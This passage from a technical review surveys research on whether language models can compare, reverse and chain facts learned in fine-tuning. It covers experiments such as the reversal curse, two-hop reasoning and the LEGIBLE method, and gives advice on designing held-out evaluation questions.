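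Chained questions gave a different result. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new chains. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all new chains whose facts had appeared in other chains during training. On chains made from facts it had seen only on their own, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

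To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced how information moved through the model. They ran it on one question, replaced a single internal state with the corresponding state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. They also converted each internal state into the words it most resembled.

To answer a comparison question, the model looked up the two values in parallel. By the fifth layer, it had retrieved the first entity's value at the position of the first name and the second entity's value at the position of the second name. Changing the first name did not affect the state that held the second value. At the position of the attribute, the model separately prepared the possible answers, such as "younger" and "older". The last three layers compared the two values and selected an answer.

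For chains, the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. This requires a copy of the second fact in the upper layers, and nothing in training leads the model to store one there unless the fact has come second in some chain. A comparison uses both facts from the lower layers, where the model stores every fact anyway. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share weights with the last four, so that both could use the same stored facts, the model slowly learned to answer chains made from facts it had seen only on their own.

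They suggest that the improvement comes late because the model can memorise comparisons sooner than it can learn a general method, but memorising takes up more room. Their main comparison experiment used about 130,000 comparisons based on 18,000 facts, or 7.2 per fact. A model can memorise every comparison, or it can store the facts and a general method for comparing them. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights during training, favours the more compact solution. A higher ratio of comparisons to facts makes memorising take up even more room, and the model learned the general method sooner when the ratio was higher.

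In a harder version, the training data never gave the values of some entities, only comparisons between them and others. The model compared these entities with each other with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and it had inferred most of the missing values. Comparisons in the training data can therefore leak the answers to held-out ones. If the training data include the facts that Zihipel is heavier than a third person and that this person is heavier than Tobameqem, the model can rank Zihipel and Tobameqem without having learned either weight.

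### How the two sets of results fit together

Both studies tested comparisons on facts that the models had seen only as statements, but the training differed in several ways:

- **Length.** Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned for 50,000 steps with 48 sequences in each. Wang and colleagues used 512 examples per step and continued long after the model had fitted the data.
- **Derived facts.** Wang and colleagues trained on facts and comparisons together, so the model could store the facts in a way that suited comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li added the comparisons later, through a LoRA adapter on a model that had already learned the biographies.
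- **Number of values.** There are 144 ordered pairs of months and 400 pairs of Wang and colleagues' values, but 10,000 pairs of majors.

The number of possible values probably matters a lot, since the same training gave 85.6% on ranking months and 53.9% on ranking majors. Familiarity with the calendar can't explain the gap, because these models had previously been trained only on biographies and had to learn the order of the months from the training questions. But neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear.

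In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tested the effect of derived facts on real-world data. They used a language model to expand 120 facts about places and 60 comparison questions into 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. After long training, a small model correctly answered 96% of comparisons based on unseen combinations, compared with 59% for a model of the same type trained without the extra data. On chained questions, the same approach raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%. The comparison questions were about whether two places were in the same country, which is easier than ranking them. The gains were also modest when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements.

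Unlike any of these experiments, a typical fine-tuning job adds new facts to a model that can already compare things, and the new data usually contains no comparisons. The model can compare the new facts only if it stores them where its existing comparison ability can use them.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for chained questions in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They fine-tuned a model with shared layers that could already answer such questions on 2,000 new facts. The model could soon use a new fact in the first step of a chain, but not in the second. They did not test comparisons. If larger models also retrieve both values in their early layers, new facts should be easier to use in a comparison than in the second step of a chain.

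### Comparisons in larger models

A model can know both numbers needed for a comparison and still give an answer that contradicts them. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare real things, such as two rivers by length, and also asked for each number separately. Ranking the items by the models' own numbers was consistently more accurate than the models' direct comparisons.

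Three other clues influenced the direct answers, most strongly the order of the names. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. Models also tended to choose the more famous item and the one whose name was more closely associated with words such as "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these clues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did.

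The largest models relied more on their numbers, especially when the two values were far apart. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not remove the contradictions. In many of the examples Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

GPT-4 had a similar problem in Allen-Zhu and Li's test. It could recall nearly all the birth dates but was much worse at comparing them. When it had to say directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of those born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would have given 54.5%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer relevant examples for that decade. Another possibility is that it relied on a rough estimate of when each person lived, which would help across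 fifty years but hardly at all within ten.

Other researchers have looked for the numbers in models' internal states. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) proposed that models represent properties such as birth year along simple directions in these states, like positions on a number line. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use these directions to compare people. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and shifted the internal state for the second name along the birth-year direction. This changed the models' answers more often than shifting it in a random direction.

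The result shows that the second person's birth year influences the answer. It doesn't show that the model compares two years, because El-Shangiti and colleagues never shifted the first person's state, and they counted any change of answer, correct or not. A model that judged only whether the second person was born early or late could produce the same result. Llama 3 8B's accuracy is also consistent with this. The model scored between 50.0% and 75.6%, depending on the wording of the prompt, even though the test included only people whose birth years it knew.

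Results for edited facts depend heavily on the training method. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on ReCoE, the question set from *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024), which includes comparison and subtraction questions about edited facts. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

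| Training method | Comparison | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 41.1 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reworded direct questions | 31.1 | 55.9 |
| Imitating a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt, on direct questions | 70.4 | 77.4 |
| The same, on questions that use the fact as one step | 86.9 | 83.1 |

The last two methods differ mainly in their training questions. Some questions use the new fact as a step towards the answer. For example, the model has to give the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling after an edit makes him the head of McDonald's. Practice in using a new fact alongside an old one therefore seems to help with comparisons too.

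Written reasoning did not help with these altered facts, and with ROME it lowered accuracy on comparisons from 41.1% to 11.9%. Gao and colleagues found that when an edit contradicts what a model learned in pretraining, writing out the reasoning can lead the model back to the old fact. In one case, the model recalled a false marriage it had learned, called it "fictional", and answered from its earlier knowledge. Written reasoning did help with more plausible updates about invented people, raising the accuracy of the group's own method from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions that needed two or three new facts.

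### Questions that need both facts

A good comparison set has to defeat two kinds of shortcut: a preference for certain words or positions, and a guess based on one fact. Evaluators can deal with the first by asking four versions of each comparison in separate conversations:

- Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem? (Yes)
- Is Tobameqem heavier than Zihipel? (No)
- Is Zihipel lighter than Tobameqem? (No)
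- Is Tobameqem lighter than Zihipel? (Yes)

The model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so a model that always says "yes", or always treats the first person named as heavier, scores zero. In *FineTuneBench*, models scored only 29% to 39% on comparisons after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The pattern of wrong answers on a set like this could show whether those models simply preferred one answer.

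However, a model can give consistent answers by guessing from one fact. If it has learned only that Zihipel is fairly heavy, it can name Zihipel as the heavier person in all four versions, and this guess will get full credit on 75% of randomly chosen pairs.

To prevent this, evaluators can compare each person with two partners, one slightly lighter and one slightly heavier. Zihipel, at 189 pounds, might have partners who weigh 179 and 199. If the model has learned only Zihipel's weight, it has no basis for answering the two comparisons differently, so it will get one of them wrong. The table shows how often several strategies would get full credit, assuming weights are spread evenly from 100 to 250 pounds. In the last column, the main person weighs between 110 and 240 pounds, and the partners are 10 pounds lighter and 10 pounds heavier.

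| Strategy | One question, random pair | All four versions, random pair | All eight questions, two close partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always say "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose at random each time | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Judge only whether the main person is heavy or light | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Judge only whether the partner is heavy or light | 75% | 75% | 15% |
| Know the main person's weight and invent a fixed weight for each partner | 67% | 67% | 19% |

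The last two strategies show that even the strictest set has a guess rate above zero. The fourth works when one partner weighs more than 175 pounds, the middle of the range, and the other weighs less. The fifth works when each invented weight happens to be on the correct side of the main person's weight.

Randomly chosen facts may not supply enough close pairs. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, but under the same assumptions only about 39 pairs would have weights within 10 pounds of each other. Evaluators who invent the facts can assign similar weights on purpose. As with the thresholds in secondary questions, some pairs should be further apart, to identify models that have learned the weights only roughly.

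Comparisons between real people or places need further balancing, because fame and word associations can also hint at an answer. Lehmann and colleagues selected a subset of their questions in which each clue favoured the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the other clues favoured. A model can't use fame to choose between random names such as Zihipel, but the order in which a question mentions them can still affect its answer.

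## Reversed and chained questions

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can answer both "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" A person who knows that Zihipel is Tobameqem's doctor and weighs 189 pounds can say how much Tobameqem's doctor weighs. For a language model, these questions are different tasks from paraphrases, although an evaluator might classify them as paraphrases because they look like rewordings. A reversed question supplies the words that came last in training and asks for the ones that came first. A chained question leaves out the name that training connected to the answer, which is Zihipel in this example.

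Mixing these questions with paraphrases makes the score hard to interpret. A model that gets 90% of the paraphrases right and none of the reversals scores 45% on a set with equal numbers of each, which looks like a general weakness with new wording.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how completely a model can fail on reversed questions. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a unique description, and divided them into three groups of 30. The training text always put the name first for one group and the description first for another. For the third group it used both orders, in separate examples, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three groups and tested it with new wordings.

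| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Reversed questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name. The reversed scores need no adjustment for this. Picking one of a group's 30 names at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

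A model may answer wrongly even when it has partly learned a fact, so "The Reversal Curse" also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. It found no significant difference across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and so no sign that training had made the right name more likely. Using a dataset more than ten times as large, a question-and-answer format or a Llama model didn't help. However, models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

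Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker, because the order of these facts in GPT-4's training data is unknown and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

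### Why the direction of training matters

The training loss suggests an explanation. When the name comes first, training raises p(description | name), the probability of the description after the name. A reversed question depends on p(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

But a language model doesn't apply this rule to its own probabilities. It computes each next token from its weights, and training changed those weights only to make the description more likely after the name. Berglund and colleagues call this update "myopic". The update may change the model's internal representation of Daphne Barrington so that her name leads to *A Journey Through Time*, but the loss doesn't reward changes that would make the title lead to her name.

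Changing the training objective changes the result, as we would expect if this explanation is right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model originally trained to fill in blanks, and found about 80% accuracy on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning objective raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals.

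### Reversals with another route to the answer

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset of new information with putting the same dataset in its prompt. Their prompt test is harder than the usual fact-in-prompt control, because the model has to find the relevant sentence among many others. For their largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, since many facts appeared more than once and long prompts made the model less accurate.

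To keep the model from relying on earlier knowledge, they took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. For example, "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They turned the hierarchy into 2,200 short articles in varied styles, with some question-answer examples, and wrote four kinds of test.

| Test | What the training data contain | What the model must recognise as true | With real words |
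| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrased | Gruds are a type of abmes. | The same fact in other words, in the same direction | Dogs are mammals. |
| Reversed | Gruds are a type of abmes. | Abmes include gruds. | Mammals include dogs. |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony. | Gruds are rony. | Dogs are warm-blooded. |
| Held-out category | Only the parent category of gruds, and facts about other categories | Anything that follows about gruds | Dogs have the properties that all mammals share. |

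A syllogism works like a chained question, with "abmes" as the bridge.

For each test item, Lampinen and colleagues computed the probability of several statements and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. They built the wrong options from facts about other categories. If "telk are zept" was true, for example, "gruds are zept" could be a wrong option, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognising words from training.

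The model did better overall with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage was small on rephrased facts and larger on reversals and syllogisms. Held-out categories were difficult with both methods, so fine-tuning can't explain all of the errors on them.

Fine-tuning alone did better than guessing on reversals within the hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the training data helped. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that birds include eagles, then asked whether eagles are a type of bird. The training data may also include the fact that eagles have wings, which links eagles to birds in the same direction as the question. The model could then answer correctly without reversing the original statement.

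Berglund and colleagues' celebrities offer no such route, because each has a single isolated fact. On that dataset, Lampinen and colleagues also found near-zero accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with nearly perfect accuracy when the facts were in the prompt. The multiple-choice format contributed to the near-zero score, as a later section explains. Real training data often fall between these two cases. A company's documents may mention a product's maker, price and launch date in several places and orders, so evaluators should search them for other routes before treating a correct reversed answer as evidence.

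In a simpler test, the model learned 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning here than with the celebrities. The invented words may be part of the reason, because the model also did worse with the celebrity dataset in its prompt when nonsense replaced the names. This test therefore probably understates how well a model can use plausible facts in its prompt.

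### Written reasoning about facts in the weights

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) distinguishes non-strict reversals, which have another route to the answer, from strict reversals, which have none. It also tests whether a model can learn to answer both kinds by writing out its reasoning.

They built two separate hierarchies of invented words and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about each. A more capable model then wrote a few example solutions to questions about the first hierarchy, showing how to recall related facts, ask intermediate questions and check a guess. After training on these examples, the model practised on 974 further prompts through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Correct answers earned the reward. Neither the examples nor the practice involved the second hierarchy,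 so it tested whether the model had learned a general skill.

Chaudhry and colleagues used a stricter test than the earlier study. The model had to list every correct answer to a question, and they scored the list with F1. They also trained the comparison models with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so extra training alone could not explain a difference.

On syllogisms, the reasoning model nearly matched a model that had the documents in its prompt, and it also did well on non-strict reversals. It did about as well on the second hierarchy as on the first, but adding ready-made inferences about the first hierarchy to the training data did not improve results on the second.

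Strict reversals remained hard. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity questions, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts at each. The reasoning model found some of the names but did much worse than a model given the facts in its prompt.

One question the model answered correctly described a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled one celebrity after another, including an architect of a floating city and a hoverboard racer, and rejected each because the achievement didn't match. Every check went from name to description, the direction it had learned. In effect, the model searched for the name that made the description most likely, which is the same method as applying Bayes' rule when all the names are equally common.

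This method fails if the model never recalls the right name. The dataset has 120 names, so a model that recalls 20 different ones at random will include the right one only a sixth of the time. Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained the model to produce random names from the dataset, which made candidates easier to find than after ordinary fine-tuning. Even when the model recalls the right name, it may recall the description incorrectly and reject the name.

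If a model is allowed to reason in writing, a reversed question tests whether it can go through the candidates and recall the relevant fact from each name. A model may be able to answer "Which of the invented people weighs 189 pounds?" this way when there are 25 people, but it can't check 100,000. Evaluators should report the number of candidates along with the score.

### Chains of invented facts

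A chained question combines two facts, using each in the direction it was trained. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. To answer, the model has to go from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on a dataset of 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the chained question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

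All four models learned the separate facts and could usually chain them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was no better than chance. For the two open models, the loss on the right answer was also about the same as the loss on an answer taken from another question. As with reversals, the models showed no sign of partial success.

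One possible cause of the failure is where the facts are stored, since the model has to look up the second fact in a later layer than the first. If facts were spread at random through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than near chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the order of storage alone can't explain the failure.

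The same models could chain facts under easier conditions. Llama 3 answered some held-out questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts from ten other chains. The first result may not involve chaining, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ.

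Llama 3 could also sometimes combine a new fact with an old one. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy averaged about 20% over 17 small datasets. The model could recall the second fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in less than a third of the cases where it could have.

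The same shortfall appears without fine-tuning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, to chain real facts from Wikidata without written reasoning. They used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. The models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. The models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, with invented names replacing the real ones.

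### Two kinds of chained question

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compared chains that contain an edited fact with chains of facts the model already knew. It found that MQuAKE, a standard set of chained questions that tests edits by changing one or more facts in a chain, mixes two very different tasks. The table shows the difference using the question "What is the capital of the country where gelato originated?" and two separate edits. The second edit comes from Shi, and the first follows the same pattern.

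| New fact | Old fact | Right answer | Role of the new fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Italy is Turin. | Gelato comes from Italy. | Turin | It supplies the answer. |
| Gelato was created in Portugal. | The capital of Portugal is Lisbon. | Lisbon | It supplies only the bridge. |

In the first case, the answer is the word that fine-tuning trained the model to produce. In the second, the training text mentions Portugal but never Lisbon. After ordinary fine-tuning, models answered 81% to 89% of the first kind of question correctly. On 213 questions of the second kind, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B each scored 30%. With their original knowledge, the same three models had answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly.

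A combined score mostly reflects the easier kind. Of the 300 two-step cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, 241 ended in a newly trained answer and 59 did not. A model that gets 81% of the first group and 30% of the second right will score

(241 × 0.81 + 59 × 0.30) / 300 = 71%,

which is the overall score Shi reports for ordinary fine-tuning on that model.

Even the high score on the first group is probably weak evidence of chaining, because fine-tuning also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. Qwen2.5 kept only 42% of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects, so it may have produced "Turin" because training had made that word likely in many contexts. Results from AlphaEdit support this explanation. This editing method ties the new answer closely to the subject's name. Models edited with it kept 93% to 99% of the neighbouring answers, but answered only 2% to 12% of questions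 correctly when the new fact came second in the chain.

The wrong answers on the second group also follow a pattern. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 answered "Rome", as if gelato still came from Italy. After learning that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave the official language of her country as "Latvia". Between 25% and 56% of the errors were of this second type, in which the model answers with the bridge (here, Latvia).

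### Replacing the bridge inside the model

Shi looked for the cause with patching, the swapping of internal states that Wang and colleagues had used to trace comparisons. In "the capital of the country where gelato originated", the phrase about gelato's country describes the bridge. To find out when the model uses the bridge, Shi first worked with unedited models and real facts. The procedure had three steps:

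1. Give the model a neutral sentence that names the bridge, such as "This is about Italy", and save its internal state at the last word, layer by layer.
2. Give it a question that describes the bridge without naming it.
3. At one layer, replace the state at the end of the description with the saved state from the same layer, and let the model finish.

With no replacement, the models answered 3% to 6% of these questions correctly. A replacement in the early to middle layers raised this to between 20% and 26%. Writing the country's name in the question raised it to between 22% and 34%, so the replacement produced most of the improvement that naming the country did. A replacement in the late layers had little effect because the model had already begun the second lookup.

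Shi then measured the squared distance between each fine-tuned model's state at the bridge and its state when reading the new entity's name, relative to the size of the second state. At the layer where Qwen2.5 finishes using the bridge, this distance rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model had learned to answer "Portugal" when asked where gelato comes from, but inside the longer question, its state at the bridge was no closer to its state for "Portugal" than before.

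Replacing that state corrected many of the answers. On a fill-in version of the 213 questions, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and several other methods scored between 21% and 28%. Replacing the bridge's state with the state for the new entity raised the scores to between 35% and 55%, while using the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The models could therefore still carry out the second step, and the main obstacle was how they represented the bridge.

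Shi interprets this as fine-tuning storing a new fact as a word to output, when the next step of a chain needs an entity as input. Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar. In training, "Hay" is the output of one fact and the input of another, and the internal state that produces a word may not be suitable for looking up a fact about it. Written reasoning avoids the problem, as it did with birth months, because the model can read the bridge it has written.

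### Training the model to read the new fact

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss on sentences that state the new fact, and w sets the weight of the added terms. The first of these is

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the internal state of the model being trained at the end of a description such as "the country of origin of gelato", and e is the original model's state at the word "Portugal" in a neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. Lowering L_read gives later layers a state like the one they would receive if the prompt had named Portugal. L_keep keeps the corresponding states for three other subjects, such as other foods, as they were before training. The training data include no chained questions.

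The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers on chained questions in which the new fact supplies only the bridge. The last two give the percentage of correct answers about neighbouring subjects that remained correct after training.

| Model | Original knowledge | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Neighbours, fine-tuning | Neighbours, LEGIBLE |
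| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 71 | 42 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 30 | 62 | 26 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 63 | 33 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 38 | 78 | 36 | 56 |

The models chained the new facts more often than their original ones, perhaps because a model may also have stored some of its original facts in a form that is hard to use in a chain. To test this, Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on true facts it already knew. On chained questions with a new second step, its accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with LEGIBLE and fell to 57% with ordinary fine-tuning.

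Shi also tested LEGIBLE with only the target e changed. Accuracy on the 213 questions fell to 22% or 23% when e was the vector that makes the model output "Portugal", and was 25% to 27% when e was the vector for "Portugal" as an input word. The extra loss term therefore helps only if its target is the state the model reaches after reading the name. This result is the strongest support for Shi's distinction between saying and reading.

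LEGIBLE also worked on Balesni and colleagues' chained questions, which combine new and old facts, when the model learned 20 facts at a time. Llama 3 answered 17% of these questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE. It could answer 67% when the question named the real entity directly.

In all these tests, though, the bridge is an entity the model already knows, such as Portugal or Scala, so there is an existing state to copy. If the bridge is Zihipel, whom the model has never encountered, the original model's state for that name contains no useful information about the person. Shi's results therefore don't show how to chain two invented facts, a task at which Balesni and colleagues found that models failed completely. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which a company using a commercial fine-tuning service usually doesn't have.

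### Exposure to chains in pretraining

A different explanation is that a model can chain facts only if its pretraining data contained chains about the same people or things. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with an extended version of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, in which each of 100,000 people also had a friend and an enemy. The pretraining data included every biography, but it included statements that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born, for only one group of people. Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of that group.

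They tried nine kinds of additional pretraining text. With the best, a small GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of chained questions about the remaining quarter of the group. It never exceeded 2% for people whose facts had appeared only in biographies. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because in one version with a Llama-style model, accuracy for these people was 99% on separate facts but 1% on chained questions.

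Extra statements that left the friend unnamed helped by themselves, but those that named the friend did not. Training on two-step chains never led to success on three-step ones. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method.

This can't be strictly true of every fact about a newly invented person, because Llama 3 did chain such facts when the second fact was an old one. The position of the new fact must therefore matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two positions separately by training small models from scratch on artificial facts. After long training, the models could chain a pair of facts if the second had already come second in a training chain, even if the first had appeared only on its own. They failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its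 own, much as Wang and colleagues had found earlier.

This pattern fits both sets of results. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, nothing in pretraining had used the birth dates of the excluded people as a second step. But the identity of Scala's creator is well known, and ordinary text may well refer to him without naming the language. Nobody has checked this in Llama 3's training data, so it remains a plausible guess.

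Wang and colleagues had traced this failure to the upper layers, which have no copy of the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* adds that training on separate facts doesn't teach these layers to look anything up, because the lower layers already find the answer and the upper ones only have to turn it into an output. The researchers therefore trained only the upper layers on separate facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The models then did much better on the chains they had failed, without seeing any new chained examples. Chains in the pretraining data are therefore not the only way to make a fact usable as a second step.

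*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this account with a different measurement, an estimate of how much information models store. It finds that answering chained questions without written reasoning seems to require learning each fact twice, while learning it once is enough with written reasoning.

Exposure and Shi's explanation therefore apply to different parts of the chain. Shi's method helps a new first fact supply the bridge. Exposure helps determine whether the model can look up the second fact from a bridge the question doesn't name. If both facts are new, as with Russ, Hay and Showing, the model faces both problems.

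A model can also lose the ability to chain facts during training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built small models that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge to the second run as if it were an input word. When the loss covered only the final answer, two of their three designs learned to chain almost all facts whose bridge had never appeared in a training chain. With the usual loss on every token, the best design peaked at 78% on average and then declined, and its six runs ended between 14% and 86%. It could still recall both facts while its chained answers got worse, so an evaluator who monitored only direct questions would have missed the decline.

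### The size of the training run

Some models may fail because they have never learned to chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained models with up to eight billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. In the test, all the facts were in the prompt, which contained three people's birth years and a statement for each of three other people that they were born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete a sentence about Bob with 1987.

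No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from choosing one of the three years at random. The largest standard models reached about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of it were added. The facts were in the prompt, so the way these models stored facts was not the problem.

A model can learn to chain facts without written reasoning from a larger training run. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested chained two facts in the prompt perfectly, and the newest commercial models can chain several facts from pretraining without writing out the steps. Running the fact-in-prompt control with written reasoning turned off shows whether a particular model has this skill.

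Model size is a less convincing explanation for the gap between new and old facts. In Shi's tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was 54% accurate with original knowledge and 30% accurate with fine-tuned facts. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 61% and 38%, which narrowed the gap only from 24 points to 23. Both models are far smaller than the largest ones, however, so a much larger model might still close the gap.

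### Making sure a question needs the chain

A model can answer a chained question without using the bridge if it already associates the first subject with the answer. For example, if a film's director was born in the city where the film is set, a model might connect the film with the city directly. Detkov and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding chains in which two entities that were not next to each other had a direct link in Wikidata. They also removed chains in which the name of one entity contained the name of a later one.

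With injected facts, evaluators can also control the training text. They should put the two facts in separate documents and search all of them for the final answer. Shi found that the answer appeared as a word in the training text for 31 of the 213 questions, often by accident. For example, one training sentence included a question about "which Asian country" someone came from, when the answer to the chained question was the continent. Removing those questions lowered the score for ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 from 30% to 21%, but lowered the score for the model's original knowledge only from 54% to 53%.

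Another check is to change the first subject so that the bridge and the right answer change too. A model that follows the chain should then change its answer. In Shi's test of facts the model already knew, the unedited Qwen2.5 still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the changed questions, which suggests that it answered those questions from the second part alone.

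## How the training text changes what a held-out question measures

"Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" is a secondary question only if the training text doesn't already answer it. Suppose a language model expands the fact that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds into a hundred short documents, and one of them mentions that Zihipel was too heavy for a ladder with a 150-pound limit. A model trained on those documents can answer by recalling that detail, without comparing 189 with 150.

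The other question types depend on the training text in the same way.

| Held-out question | What the training text also contains | What the model can do instead of the intended task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many pounds would a scale show if Zihipel stepped on it? | Twenty rewordings of the fact | Match the question to a close variant |
| Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem? | A list of people in order of weight | Recall who comes first |
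| Which of the invented people weighs 189 pounds? | "The person who weighs 189 pounds is Zihipel." | Complete the sentence |
| How many pounds does Tobameqem's doctor weigh? | "Tobameqem's doctor weighs 189 pounds." | Complete the sentence |

Overlap of this kind can account for most of a score. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three widely used question sets in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. None of the sets had exact duplicates, but 28% to 34% of the sampled test questions had a reworded copy in the training data, and most copies differed by only a word or two. On one of the sets, Natural Questions, a fine-tuned BART model correctly answered 68% of the questions that had a copy in training. It correctly answered 10% of new questions whose answer had appeared in training with a different question, and 0.8% of new questions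 whose answer was also new. Its overall score was 26.5%, and about 22 of those points came from questions with copies. A program that looked up the most similar training question and returned its answer scored 26.7%.

### Varied examples against one repeated statement

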